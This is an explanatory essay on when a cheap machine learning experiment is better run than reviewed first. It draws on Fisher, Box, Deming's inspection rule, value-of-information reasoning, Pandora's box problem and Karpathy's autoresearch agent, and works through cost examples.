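# When running a cheap experiment beats reviewing its design first

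## What it means to review an experiment, run it, or check it afterwards

In machine learning, a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to examples. Much of the research consists of changing the program or its examples, training it again, and checking whether it does better. Before running such an experiment, a researcher can ask someone else to look for faults in it. Suppose she is building a spam filter and wants to train it on short messages first and long ones later. Her script is ready and would take five minutes to run. A colleague offers to read the plan and the code first, which would take half an hour, long enough to run the script six times.

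The colleague's reading would be a design review, which means studying an experiment's plan or code before anyone runs it, to find faults or judge whether it is worth running. The run is the execution of the experiment. If she starts the script at once and the colleague goes through the results, he is doing a post-run check, which means examining the finished experiment before anyone relies on its conclusion.

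A design reviewer has the plan and the code, and must predict what will happen when the code runs. Running the experiment produces scores or a crash. Someone checking it afterwards has the scores, the code and the logs, which are the program's record of which files it read, how its errors were distributed and where it stopped. This person has all the information the design reviewer had, and more, so the reason to review first must be the time and resources the run takes, or problems that nobody can fix once it is over.

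A plan can range from one line in a notebook to a formally registered experiment, as in *rTaste* (2026), a test of research judgement in AI agents. The agent must implement the experiment without changing its hypothesis, method, controls or evaluation, even if a change would make the experiment easier or the registered outcome more likely. (A control is an added run whose correct result the researcher knows in advance.) After the agent submits its work, the evaluation must regenerate the raw outputs on a clean machine.

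### Data, scores and noise

The spam filter learns from training data, say ten thousand messages that people have already labelled. For each message, the program predicts a label, compares it with the true one, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. Good performance on these messages proves little, since the program can memorise them. Researchers therefore hold some labelled messages back. They use one portion, the validation data, to compare versions of the filter and decide which to keep. They leave the other portion, the test data, alone until they have made all their choices. The score is the result of such a measurement, here the percentage of messages that the filter sorts correctly. For some tasks the score is an error, and lower is better.

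Training also involves chance. The program starts from random internal numbers and usually processes its examples in shuffled order, and both depend on a starting value called the seed. Changing only the seed changes the score, and the spread of scores across such repeats is called seed noise.

In an invented example, the old filter, trained with five different seeds, scores 80.1, 80.4, 80.6, 80.9 and 81.0. The mean is 80.6 and the standard deviation *s*, the usual measure of spread, is about 0.37. The new filter, trained once, scores 81.1, which is half a point above that mean, but the gain could be luck. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*, or 0.52, so even if the new idea did nothing, one new run would beat one old run by half a point or more about one time in six. With *n* runs of each version, the standard deviation of the difference between the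 two averages falls to *s* × √(2/*n*). For five runs each, that is 0.23, and a half-point gain is much less likely to arise by luck. Five runs of the new filter take twenty-five minutes, less than the colleague's half hour.

Chance is also the reason for keeping two sets of messages back. If twenty versions of the filter are equally good and their scores have the same spread as before, the highest validation score will be on average about 1.87 × *s*, or 0.7 of a point, above their common mean. Reporting that score for the chosen version therefore tends to overstate how good it is. Its score on the test data is fairer because those data played no part in the choice.

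### Two questions for a reviewer

Someone who says "Have a look at this before I run it" may be asking whether the experiment will work, in the sense of raising the score, or whether the result would mean anything, whatever it turns out to be.

A good deal of recent research is about predicting an experiment's result before anyone runs it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), the task is to predict, from descriptions of two research ideas, which will do better on a set of benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare methods. Anyone can check the answer by implementing both ideas. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose experiments, explains why such predictions are useful. A researcher who can predict an outcome accurately does not need the run, and can save the computing budget for experiments whose outcomes are uncertain.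 A review that predicts the result is therefore a substitute for the run, but rather a poor one when the run takes five minutes, because the run gives the score itself, give or take some variation between random seeds.

The second question is different in kind, because a higher score may not answer it. Suppose a forgotten setting makes the researcher's new script go through the training data twice as often as the old one did, and the score rises. The new filter is better than the old one, but nobody can tell whether the order of the messages had anything to do with it.

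By Bayes' rule, once a gain has appeared, the odds that the order helps are the prior odds multiplied by a ratio, which is the probability of a gain if the order helps divided by the probability of a gain if it does not. Suppose she first gave her idea a 20 per cent chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4. In a sound design, a gain might appear 80 per cent of the time if the order helps and 10 per cent of the time if it does not. The ratio is then 8, the odds become 2 to 1, and her confidence should rise to about 67 per cent. With the doubled training, a gain is likely either way, say 90 per cent of the time if the order helps and 85 per cent if it does not. The ratio is then about 1.06, and her confidence should rise only from 20 per cent to about 21.

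She can see from the run that a gain appeared, but not how likely a gain was if the idea were useless, so she can't judge what the gain is worth. Ten more seeds would reduce the noise but leave the doubled training in place. Running the old order of messages with the doubled training would settle the matter, but somebody has to suspect the fault before thinking of that run. Flaws that leave the results looking as they would if the design were sound are called silent flaws, and a later section collects real examples. Visible flaws produce a crash or an absurd score, so running the experiment exposes them without a reviewer.

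Conversely, a sound experiment whose score stays flat fails by the first standard, but it may still give a good reason to drop the idea.

### Checking a plan and trying it

Checking a piece of work can be easier or harder than producing it. People often assume it is easier, which makes half an hour of a colleague's time seem a small amount to spend on a review. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of both cases. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but a moment to check. Following someone else's data-processing program closely enough to be sure of it, however, can take as long as writing a new one. Many scientific hypotheses are also harder to check than to propose. For example, anyone can suggest a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

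Machine learning experiments tend to be among the exceptions. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) describes a situation in which AI systems propose ideas quickly and with little effort, training is slow, and many of the ideas do not improve the score. Someone reading each proposal carefully would soon fall behind. But an experiment, unlike the sudoku, can be checked by trying it as well as by reading the plan. Wei notes that reading a program for correctness is tedious, but anyone with a good set of test cases can check it quickly by running it. Validation data serve the same purpose when the question is whether an idea raises the score. They don't show whether the gain means what the researcher thinks it means, and she has no ready-made answers to check that against unless she builds some in as controls.

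How far running an experiment can replace reviewing its design also depends on what counts as "slow" and "fast". The five-minute run is short by machine learning standards, while the best-known argument for reviewing first comes from a science where experiments are slow.

### Fisher's post-mortem

Ronald Fisher had worked out much of the modern theory of experimental design by the time he gave his *Presidential Address* to the first Indian Statistical Congress (Fisher, 1938). He said there, in a remark statisticians have repeated ever since, that consulting a statistician only after an experiment is over is often just asking for a "post mortem examination", which might show what the experiment died of (quoted in Cook, 2010).

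Fisher had done that kind of work himself. In 1919 Sir John Russell, the director of Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in Hertfordshire, brought him in to examine the station's records and say whether they held more information than the staff had found (Speed, 1990, *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*). Each trial behind such records took a season, because an experimenter had to mark out plots, manure some of them, wait for the crop, and weigh it. If a trial went wrong, the next chance came a year later in different weather, so nobody could repeat exactly the same trial.

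Fisher's 1926 essay, which Speed introduces, illustrates how slow repetition was. In its example, an acre with manure yields 10 per cent more than a similar acre without. Fisher estimated that it would take about 500 years of records to learn from experience alone how large a difference chance produces one year in twenty. With the mathematical theory of errors, ten years of records would be enough. If those records put the standard error of the difference at 3 per cent, the threshold is about 6.7 per cent, and a difference of 10 per cent exceeds it. Fisher then showed how to do without the earlier years. An experimenter can divide the land into many small plots, draw lots to decide which get manure, and use the variation among plots with the same treatment to estimate the effect of chance within one season.

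This only works if somebody draws the lots before sowing. Fisher (1934), in *The Contributions of Rothamsted to the Development of the Science of Statistics*, argues that the layout of the field and the analysis of the figures are two aspects of a single problem, and says that earlier experimenters had used layouts that could not yield a valid test. Plots in a regular pattern can make the estimate of error consistently too large or too small. A statistician can point this out after the harvest, but can no longer assign the manure by lot. Russell had given general advice for preventing such problems in 1926, which Speed quotes. He said to ask first whether the question is "framed in such a way that a definite answer can be given", which is the second of the reviewer's two questions.

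Careful planning could not replace data from more seasons. Speed objects that Fisher's method measures the variation between plots within one year, which is frequently far smaller than the year-to-year variation a farmer has to live with. When Fisher could test a design without growing a new crop, he did. According to Speed, in 1926 Fisher could not yet have named one successful experiment on his own principles. So he used arithmetic to demonstrate the gain in precision, laying random arrangements over the yields of an old trial, published in 1911, in which a whole field of mangolds (a fodder beet) had received uniform treatment.

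### When results come back in minutes

George Box, a statistician largely self-taught from books by Fisher and his followers, met the opposite conditions in industry, where results came back within days and occasionally within minutes. In 1948 he joined the British chemical company ICI and suggested that its chemists design their experiments statistically. They told him that they had tried it and it had not worked. Box (1999), in *Statistics as a Catalyst to Learning by Scientific Method Part II*, explains that they had fixed one enormous plan in advance, covering every combination of every factor that anybody thought important. After a few runs they could see that they should be using much higher temperatures and pressures and that some of the factors did nothing. They gave up on the plan because it had required them to make all the decisions when they knew least, and they saw no reason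 to lose the advantage of quick results.

A colleague reading the spam-filter plan is in much the same position as those planners. He would spend some of his half hour trying to work out things he could learn from the first run.

Box advocates designing experiments carefully rather than just running things to see what happens. In *Statistics for Discovery* (2000), he describes engineers at SKF, the bearing manufacturer, who were about to compare two types of casing with about four runs of each. Christer Hellstrand, a statistically trained colleague, suggested varying two more things in the same experiment, a heat treatment and how much the balls touch the casing. Three factors at two settings each make eight combinations, so testing all three took about as many runs as testing the casing alone. None of the changes did much separately, but heat treatment and closer contact together made the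 bearings last five times as long. Box thinks it almost certain that the company's engineers had missed this effect for decades because they had always varied one factor at a time. More runs of that kind, however cheap, would not have revealed it.

Box compares discovery to a detective following one clue to the next, and formal testing to a trial, where strict rules govern the evidence. Quick runs suit discovery, because a researcher who only wants to know what to try next can accept a result too doubtful to publish.

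Ness, in a blog post on the economics of experiments, observes that Fisher's contemporaries had to choose their questions, factors and amount of data before seeing any results, whereas an investigator who gets results quickly can use early data to make some of these choices. The difficulty then moves to the analysis, where Ness says exploring the data wastes time at best and leads to biased conclusions at worst. For example, comparing the twenty equally good spam filters takes a hundred minutes of running and produces a winner whose 0.7-point lead over the average is luck.

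## When a review is worth its cost: the break-even rule

The colleague's half-hour review and the five-minute run both give the researcher information, and both take time, so she can compare them by weighing what she would learn from each against the time it takes. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out because someone learned something before making it. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, developed mathematical techniques for applying this kind of reasoning to business problems. *The Value of Information in War*, an essay for general readers, credits Ronald Howard of Stanford with inventing information value theory in 1966 and explains the theory using the example of an umbrella.

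In the essay's example, there is a 10 per cent chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit, so going out without an umbrella costs $50 on average. Suppose an umbrella costs $20, which makes it worth buying. Someone who knew for certain whether it would rain would buy the umbrella only one day in ten, at an average cost of $2. That knowledge saves $18 on average, so no forecast is worth more than $18. *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, also uses an expert who is always right, called a clairvoyant, to set an upper limit on the value of information.

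A real forecast is worth less than that, and sometimes nothing. The umbrella is worth buying whenever the chance of rain is above 4 per cent ($20 divided by $500). Suppose a forecaster can only distinguish days with a 30 per cent chance of rain from days with a 5 per cent chance. The owner of the suit would buy the umbrella on both kinds of day, so she should pay nothing for a forecast that doesn't change her decision.

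The same goes for a design review. If the researcher will start her script whatever her colleague tells her, his half hour is wasted. This often happens when he answers the first of the two questions, whether the idea will raise the score, because "I doubt it" is no reason to cancel a five-minute run. Even a perfect outcome forecast, meaning a judgement of the score made before the run, can save no more than the time and compute the run would take.

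Linköping University teaches the general problem as two decisions, first whether to acquire new data and then what to do with the information in hand. The net gain from acquiring the data is the value of the information minus its cost, so both must be in the same unit. Dollars work here because they can measure reviewer time, computer time and the damage from a false conclusion.

### Deriving the rule

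The calculation needs ten quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | chance that the design has a flaw |
| *r* | cost of the review |
| *c* | cost of the run |
| *d* | cost of diagnosing a visible failure |
| *v* | share of flaws that are visible |
| *s*₁ | review's sensitivity to visible flaws, meaning the share of them it finds |
| *s*₂ | review's sensitivity to silent flaws |
| *L* | loss from believing a false result |
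| *f* | false-alarm rate, the share of sound designs that the reviewer wrongly faults |
| *a* | cost of a false alarm |

Assume that a design has at most one flaw, that the researcher fixes any flaw found, and that the fix costs the same before the run as after it.

If she runs the experiment first, she pays *c*. With probability *pv* the design has a visible flaw. Someone then spends *d* working out what went wrong, and she pays *c* again for the corrected run. With probability *p*(1 − *v*) the flaw is silent, so she believes the false result and loses *L*. Her expected cost is

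*c* + *pv*(*c* + *d*) + *p*(1 − *v*)*L*.

If her colleague reviews the design first, she pays *r* at the start and still pays *c* for a run. With probability 1 − *p* the design is sound, and in a fraction *f* of those cases he raises a false alarm, which costs *a*. He misses a fraction 1 − *s*₁ of the visible flaws and 1 − *s*₂ of the silent ones, and those do the same damage as before. Her expected cost is now

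*r* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*fa* + *pv*(1 − *s*₁)(*c* + *d*) + *p*(1 − *v*)(1 − *s*₂)*L*.

Subtracting one from the other removes the first *c* and everything the reviewer misses. Reviewing first is cheaper when

***r* + (1 − *p*)*fa* < *p*[*v* *s*₁(*c* + *d*) + (1 − *v*)*s*₂*L*].**

The left side is the cost of the review, including the trouble it causes when the design was fine, and the right side is what the review saves. For a perfect reviewer, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are 1 and *f* is 0, so the right side becomes *p*[*v*(*c* + *d*) + (1 − *v*)*L*], which is the most any review can be worth.

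The cost of the run appears only in the term for visible flaws. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of a crash but not the harm from a false conclusion. *L* is the loss that remains after any checks the researcher makes on her finished results, so it is smaller if she checks them carefully before using them.

The rule barely changes if she would drop a flawed design instead of repairing it. A review that catches a visible flaw then saves the only run rather than the second one, and the saving is still *c* + *d*. For a silent flaw, *L* must include the cost of the run she would otherwise have made.

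### Deming's rule for factories

Factories have long used a simpler version of this rule. W. Edwards Deming was a statistician who taught quality control to Japanese industry from 1950. In *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, Deming (1989) considers a manufacturer who builds a product from purchased parts. The manufacturer can inspect each part on arrival, or install them all uninspected and repair whatever fails the final test.

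Let *p* be the fraction of parts that are bad, *k*₁ the cost of inspecting a part, and *k*₂ the cost of taking apart, repairing and retesting a product that failed because of a bad one. Let *k* be the average cost of finding a good replacement. The cost per part is *k*₁ + *pk* with inspection and *p*(*k*₂ + *k*) without it, so inspection adds *k*₁ − *pk*₂. The manufacturer should therefore inspect every part if *p* is above *k*₁/*k*₂, and none if it is below.

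The break-even rule becomes Deming's when every flaw is visible (*v* = 1), the reviewer finds them all (*s*₁ = 1) and raises no false alarms (*f* = 0), and diagnosis costs nothing (*d* = 0). The rule is then *r* < *pc*, or *p* > *r*/*c*. Deming's failure cost, *k*₂, includes the work of taking the product apart, so strictly it corresponds to *c* + *d*.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) illustrates the rule with a card game. A player deals fifteen cards as incoming parts, and every club is defective, so *p* is a quarter. If inspection costs $1 and a failure $10, break-even is at one tenth, and the player should inspect everything. This costs $20 on average, compared with $42.50 for letting the clubs through. If inspection costs $2 and a failure $5, *p* is still a quarter but break-even is at four tenths, so the player should let the clubs through. This costs $28.75 on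 average, compared with $40 for inspecting everything.

Deming met a television manufacturer that was getting this wrong. The company tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each, and found one or two bad ones in ten thousand. Replacing a bad circuit at the end of the line cost about $30, so testing would have paid only if at least one circuit in a hundred had been bad. The company was losing nearly 30 cents on every circuit. Each set had 60 circuits, so the loss came to $17.76 per set, almost a tenth of what the set cost to make. The engineer in charge thought he didn't need statistical quality control because he was inspecting everything.

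In a bank, the same rule gave the opposite answer. Checking a transaction cost 25 cents, correcting an error later cost $500 on average, and the staff made about one error per thousand transactions. Break-even was one error per two thousand, so Deming recommended checking every transaction. But his formula doesn't account for missed errors, and he says that a person checking such work finds only half of them, or two thirds at best. If a check catches half of the errors, it saves 0.001 × 0.5 × $500 on average, or 25 cents, which is what it costs. Deming preferred to have two people do the work separately and let a machine compare the answers, because they would seldom make the same mistake.

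The rule also needs a fairly stable *p*. Papadakis (1985) stresses that the rule assumes the process is monitored continuously and that no batches come from periods when it was out of control. He analyses several factory cases in which inspecting everything was the right response and saved money. Deming wanted companies to improve their processes until they could stop inspecting, but in several of these cases they had not managed it after a long time.

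Deming's most important assumption is that the final test catches every bad part. If it does, a bad part leads at worst to a repair before the product leaves the factory. He knew that some faults, such as those in chrome plating, are so expensive to detect that the customer finds them, often months later. He called these latent defects and advised preventing them by improving the process. He thought his theory would still apply to repairs after the sale if anyone knew the costs, but an unhappy customer also takes away future business, and he considered that loss potentially enormous and impossible to estimate. Baudin (2017) makes the same complaint in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*. He finds no fault with the logic of Deming's formula, except that the cost of accepting a bad part is mostly damage to the company's reputation.

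Silent flaws are latent defects in experiments. The score is the final test, and a design with a silent flaw passes it.

### The rule in dollars

Most machine learning runs on graphics processors (GPUs). Suppose one rents for $2.50 an hour and a reviewer's time costs $119 an hour; the sources for both prices are discussed later. The colleague's half hour then costs *r* = $59.50. The five-minute spam-filter run costs 21 cents, so the review costs as much as about 286 runs.

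Suppose also that three designs in ten have a flaw (*p* = 0.3), that the colleague finds half the flaws of either kind (*s*₁ = *s*₂ = 0.5), and that false alarms and diagnosis cost nothing for now. If every flaw is visible, the review pays when $59.50 < 0.3 × 0.5 × *c*, so the run has to cost more than about $397, or 159 GPU-hours. For the five-minute run, even a reviewer who found every flaw would be worth only 0.3 × 21 cents, or about 6 cents, which is less than the cost of two seconds of the colleague's time.

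Now suppose that a fifth of the flaws are silent. The right side of the rule becomes 0.12*c* + 0.03*L*. For the five-minute run, the first term is less than 3 cents, so the second must account for nearly all of the review's $59.50 cost. The review is worth its cost once *L* exceeds about $1,980, which at $119 an hour is nearly seventeen hours of work, or about two working days. If the researcher only wants to know which version to try next, a false result might waste an hour of her time. But if she is about to spend a week building on the result, the half-hour review is worth having, even though it costs hundreds of times as much as the run.

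Diagnosing a failure also takes human time, which can matter more than the machine time. A crash with a clear error message may take a minute to understand, while an absurdly low score may take an afternoon. Deming noticed this in products with many parts, where it is easy to blame the wrong part and two may have failed at once. The table shows how the thresholds fall as diagnosis gets slower, with the other assumptions unchanged.

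| Time to diagnose a visible failure | If all flaws are visible, review pays for runs above | If a fifth are silent, review of the five-minute run pays when *L* is above |
|---|---|---|
| none | $397 (159 GPU-hours) | $1,980 |
| 1 hour | $278 (111 GPU-hours) | $1,510 |
| 2 hours | $159 (63 GPU-hours) | $1,030 |
| 3 hours | $40 (16 GPU-hours) | $550 |

When a flaw takes about three hours and twenty minutes to track down, reviewing the five-minute run becomes worthwhile even if every flaw is visible. This holds only if the reviewer still finds half the flaws. But a colleague who reads the code for thirty minutes will probably notice fewer than half of the flaws that take three hours to track down with the failed run and its logs on the screen. As *d* goes up, *s*₁ is likely to come down, so the last rows of the table are too favourable to the review.

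False alarms, by contrast, make a review less worthwhile. If the colleague wrongly faults one sound design in five, and each time it takes an hour to show that he is mistaken, that adds 0.7 × 0.2 × $119, or $16.66, to the cost of the review. With a fifth of the flaws silent and no cost for diagnosis, the threshold for *L* rises from $1,980 to about $2,540. If the researcher instead believes him and drops an idea worth $1,000, the false alarms add $140, more than twice the price of the review, and the threshold is about $6,650.

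### When nobody knows *p* or *L*

One objection is that the researcher can't look up most of these numbers. Nobody knows in advance how much harm a false result will do, and if she knew how likely her design was to have a flaw, she would probably know where to look for the flaw.

She doesn't need a precise figure for *L*, though. She can solve the rule for the value at which the decision changes:

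*L*\* = [*r* + (1 − *p*)*fa* − *p* *v* *s*₁(*c* + *d*)] / [*p*(1 − *v*)*s*₂].

Then she only has to judge whether the loss from a false result would exceed *L*\*, which is two days of work in the example. She can often judge this with some confidence, because the loss is far below the threshold when she uses the result to decide what to try that afternoon, and usually far above it when the result goes into a product.

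She can check how much a guess matters by changing it. If the chance of a flaw, *p*, is 10 per cent, *L*\* for the five-minute run rises from $1,980 to about $5,950. If it is 60 per cent, *L*\* falls to about $990. If she is sure that *p* is between 10 and 60 per cent and accepts the other assumptions, she can skip the review when *L* is a few hundred dollars and ask for it when *L* is $10,000. She needs a better estimate of *p* only when *L* is between about $990 and $5,950.

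Past experience can supply an estimate of the chance that a design is flawed. Baudin, writing about deliveries of parts, uses a formula from Laplace that works even with a short record. If every flaw rate is assumed to be equally likely at first, and *m* of *n* designs then turn out to be flawed, the chance of a flaw in the next one is (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Two flawed designs out of eight give 3/10, the figure in the example. Eight designs with no known flaws give 1/10 rather than zero. The estimate is likely to be too low, because a design with an undiscovered flaw is counted as sound.

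Deming recommends gathering the evidence deliberately. Even when inspection costs more than it saves, he tells manufacturers to look at some of the incoming material so that they notice if it changes. Near break-even, where inspecting everything costs about the same as inspecting nothing, he would inspect everything to learn faster. A research group could do the same by thoroughly reviewing some of its cheap experiments, including some whose results looked fine.

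For suppliers whose quality is completely unpredictable, Deming gives rules from Joyce Orsini's doctoral thesis that depend only on the costs of an inspection and a failure. A buyer should skip inspection when a failure costs less than ten times as much as an inspection, and inspect everything when it costs at least a thousand times as much. In between, the buyer tests 200 parts from each lot and inspects the rest only if any of those are bad. A research group rarely has 200 similar designs to sample, but it can use the first two rules as a rough guide. If a review costs $59.50, the group would skip it when the average flaw costs less than $595, and review every design when the average flaw costs $59,500 or more.

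The review's sensitivity to silent flaws is the hardest number to estimate. If the colleague finds one in ten instead of one in two, *L*\* rises from $1,980 to about $9,900. The researcher can't tell from her records how often he finds them, because the records include only the silent flaws he caught. She could plant known flaws in a few designs and count how many he catches.

### Choosing among several designs

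So far the researcher has had to decide whether to review a single design, but often she has several and wants the best. Economists have studied a similar choice, called Pandora's problem, since Martin Weitzman published it in 1979. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019) describe it in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with a prize inside. She knows how likely each possible prize is, but she has to pay to open a box and see what it holds. She can keep only one prize, and it must come from a box she has opened. She wants the largest prize she can get after subtracting what she spent on opening boxes.

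The best strategy might seem to depend on every possible sequence of discoveries. Weitzman proved that one number per box is enough. A box's reservation value σ is the solution of

E[max(*V* − σ, 0)] = cost of opening,

where *V* is the unknown prize and E means the average over its possible values. If the searcher already had a prize worth exactly σ, the chance of finding something better in the box would just repay the cost of looking. She should open the boxes in order of σ, from the highest down, and stop when the best prize she has seen exceeds the σ of every closed box.

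*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) repeats an example from Weitzman. Box A costs 15 to open and holds 55 or 100 with equal probability. Box B costs 20 to open and holds 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. For A, 0.5 × (100 − σ) = 15, so σ is 70. For B, 0.2 × (240 − σ) = 20, so σ is 140. The searcher should open B first, although its average prize is 48 and A's is 77.5. If she finds 240 she stops, and otherwise she opens A. This nets her 78 on average, compared with 75 if she starts with A. If she started with A, she would open B whatever she found, so seeing A's prize first wouldn't help her decide whether to continue.

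A researcher can run a design without reviewing it, so the closer comparison is a version in which the searcher may take a box unopened. Opening a box then stands for reviewing a design, and taking a box stands for running the design. In Weitzman's example, this option raises the best average payoff from 78 to 90. The searcher opens B, and if it is empty she takes A without looking. She would take A whether it held 55 or 100, so paying 15 to open it could not change her decision.

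Reservation values alone no longer give the best strategy in this version. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg describe an example by Laura Doval with three boxes, in which the searcher should open one and use what she finds to decide which of the other two to open next. But Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, build on earlier work by Guha and colleagues to show that there is always a fairly simple best strategy. The searcher picks a group of boxes, puts them in a fixed order, and starts opening all but the last. If one contains a prize above a threshold set for that box, she switches to Weitzman's rule for all the boxes that remain. If none does, she takes the last box of the group unopened. That is the only box she would ever take unopened, whatever she finds in the others.

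Fu and colleagues prove that finding the best order is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time when there are many boxes. Their proof shows that a method that always found the best order could also solve the famously hard problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with the same sum. The result holds even if every prize is worth 0, ½ or 1. But they also give a practical method that can get as close to the best payoff as anyone likes, though getting closer takes more computing.

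Much simpler strategies do reasonably well. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg point out that the searcher can get at least half of the best possible payoff by choosing the better of two plans. One is to follow Weitzman's rule as if she had to open every box she takes, and the other is to take the box with the highest average without opening any. In the example with A and B, these plans earn 78 and 77.5 out of a possible 90. She can do better by deciding at the start which boxes she will never open and in what order to open the others. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, Guha and colleagues showed that the best plan of this kind always earns at least 80 per cent of the maximum.

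Taking a box ends the search in Pandora's problem, but an experimenter can run one design, look at the score, and run another. So a researcher doesn't have to review every design but one. Running twenty versions of the spam filter costs $4.17, compared with $1,190 to review them all. The boxes also hold unrelated prizes, whereas a researcher often learns something from one experiment that applies to the next. Beyhaghi and Cai survey versions of the problem in which the searcher can keep several prizes or the prizes are related, and most of these are harder to solve.

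The comparison works best for a group that can afford only one large training run and has to choose a design for it. If the group can test its designs at a small scale, each small run is like opening a box. Weitzman's rule gives the group a reason to start with a risky design that might do extremely well, like box B, before a safer one with a better average. But the rule assumes that the searcher sees what the box really holds. If a small run has a flaw that goes unnoticed, she may see 240 in an empty box and, following the rule, she would then stop searching and take it.

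## What a run costs and what a review costs

The break-even rule uses one cost for the run and one for the review, each made up of several parts. AI agents, programs that write and run code on their own to reach a goal, have made some of those parts much cheaper.

| Part of the cost | Effect of AI agents |
|---|---|
| Run: implementation (turning the idea into working code) | much cheaper |
| Run: computing | the same price per hour |
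| Run: waiting | as long as before, but nobody has to sit through it |
| Run: reading the result | almost free if one number decides, otherwise little changed |
| Review: expert time | cheap if a language model does the reading |
| Review: delay | minutes for a model, the same as before for a person |
| Review: false alarms | a person often still has to settle them |

Computing is the easiest part to price. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, suggests renting a machine with eight H100s, a type of Nvidia GPU, for around $24 an hour. That is about $3 per GPU-hour, compared with $2.50 in the earlier examples, so a five-minute run costs 25 cents instead of 21. The reviewer's $119 an hour comes to $238,000 over a 2,000-hour working year, which has to cover benefits and overheads as well as salary.

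Writing the code for an experiment often costs far more than running it. Suppose a colleague spends half an hour reviewing a plan before anyone writes the code, which would take a day. Eight hours at $119 is $952, and he saves all of it if he finds a flaw that sinks the idea. With the earlier figures (three designs in ten have a flaw and he finds half of them), his review saves an average of 0.15 × $952, or about $143, and costs $59.50. If an agent can write the same code for $2, his review saves only about 34 cents on average, including the GPU time. So cheap code can make reviewing the plan no longer worthwhile, even if computing costs the same as before.

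Computing has also become cheaper, mostly through work by people rather than AI. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, training GPT-2, a language model from 2019, originally cost around $43,000 and now costs about $48 with nanochat, Karpathy's small training program. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. At $24 an hour, the price of a run fell from $18 to 57 cents. The official history credits four of the 77 records to AI agents, each with a human co-contributor.

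### Seven hundred runs without a review

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) skips almost all design review. It gives an agent a small language model to train on one GPU and leaves it to experiment overnight. The program has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the score, and the agent must not change it. The second contains the agent's instructions, which a person writes. The third contains the model and the training procedure, and the agent can change anything in it.

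The agent edits that third file, trains the model for five minutes, and checks the validation score. This score is the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of held-back text, so lower is better. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it discards the change and tries another. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night, and the researcher finds a log in the morning.

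In March 2026 Karpathy reported that the agent had run about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training (Kahn, 2026, *The Karpathy Loop*). At twelve an hour, two days would allow only 576 runs, so some may have stopped early or run side by side. Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained 11 per cent faster. adlrocha gives the training times as 2.02 hours before and 1.80 after.

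If all 700 experiments ran for five minutes on one GPU, the computing cost about $175, not counting the agent's fees. Reviewing each for half an hour would have taken 350 hours and cost $41,650. The changes saved only 0.22 hours per training run on a $24-an-hour machine, or $5.28, so Karpathy would have to train the larger model about 33 times to recover the $175. The search is worth much more if the same changes also speed up models that are expensive to train.

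Before the first run, Karpathy fixed the data, the time limit and the scoring method for every experiment. If a colleague had spent half an hour checking those choices, the review would have cost 8.5 cents per experiment.

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that companies have used for years to search automatically for better models and settings. Kahn explains that AutoML systems tend to choose changes by random variation or by imitating evolution, while Karpathy's agent can read research papers, form a hypothesis and write whatever code it needs. Running many experiments without reviewing them first is therefore an old practice, but people used to have to define the possible changes in advance.

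Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, tried *autoresearch* on a model for his company's internal data and reported on X that he got a 19 per cent improvement after 37 experiments in one night. Some of the gain may be luck, since the agent kept whatever scored best.

### Runs that take hours or months

This approach becomes harder to use as runs get longer. On MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions for testing AI agents, a run can take nine hours. That costs $27 on one H100, so a colleague who finds half the flaws in designs like those above would save only about $4 of computing per review. But *autoresearch* could try 108 ideas in nine hours. If a researcher can do nothing useful until the result arrives, she also loses a working day, worth $952. The half-hour review is then well worth its cost, but it probably isn't if she has other work to do.

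For the largest models, the cost of computing alone justifies a review. Training a model on 10,000 GPUs for ninety days, at $3 per GPU-hour, costs about $65 million. A half-hour review would pay for itself if it prevented one wasted run in a million. Having ten experts study the plan for a month would cost about $190,000, and would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a wasted run by 0.3 percentage points.

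### Steinhardt's rule and the pilot run

Most experiments cost more than 25 cents and much less than $65 million. For these, a researcher can often learn something useful without a review or a full run. Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, proposes starting with whatever is most informative per unit of time.

When a project has several parts that must all succeed, many people start with the easy parts, and waste that work if a hard part turns out to be impossible. But starting with the hardest part can also be a mistake if that part takes a very long time.

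Suppose there are two parts. They take *T*₁ and *T*₂ hours, they fail with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, and the researcher gives up if either fails. If she starts with the first part, she expects to spend *T*₁ + (1 − *q*₁)*T*₂ hours. If she starts with the second, she expects to spend *T*₂ + (1 − *q*₂)*T*₁. The first order is quicker when

*q*₁/*T*₁ > *q*₂/*T*₂.

A researcher should start with the part of a project that has the higher chance of failure per hour. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes half an hour and fails 10 per cent of the time, and a hard one takes four hours and fails 60 per cent of the time. The chance of failure per hour is 0.2 for the easy task and 0.15 for the hard one, so the easy task should come first.

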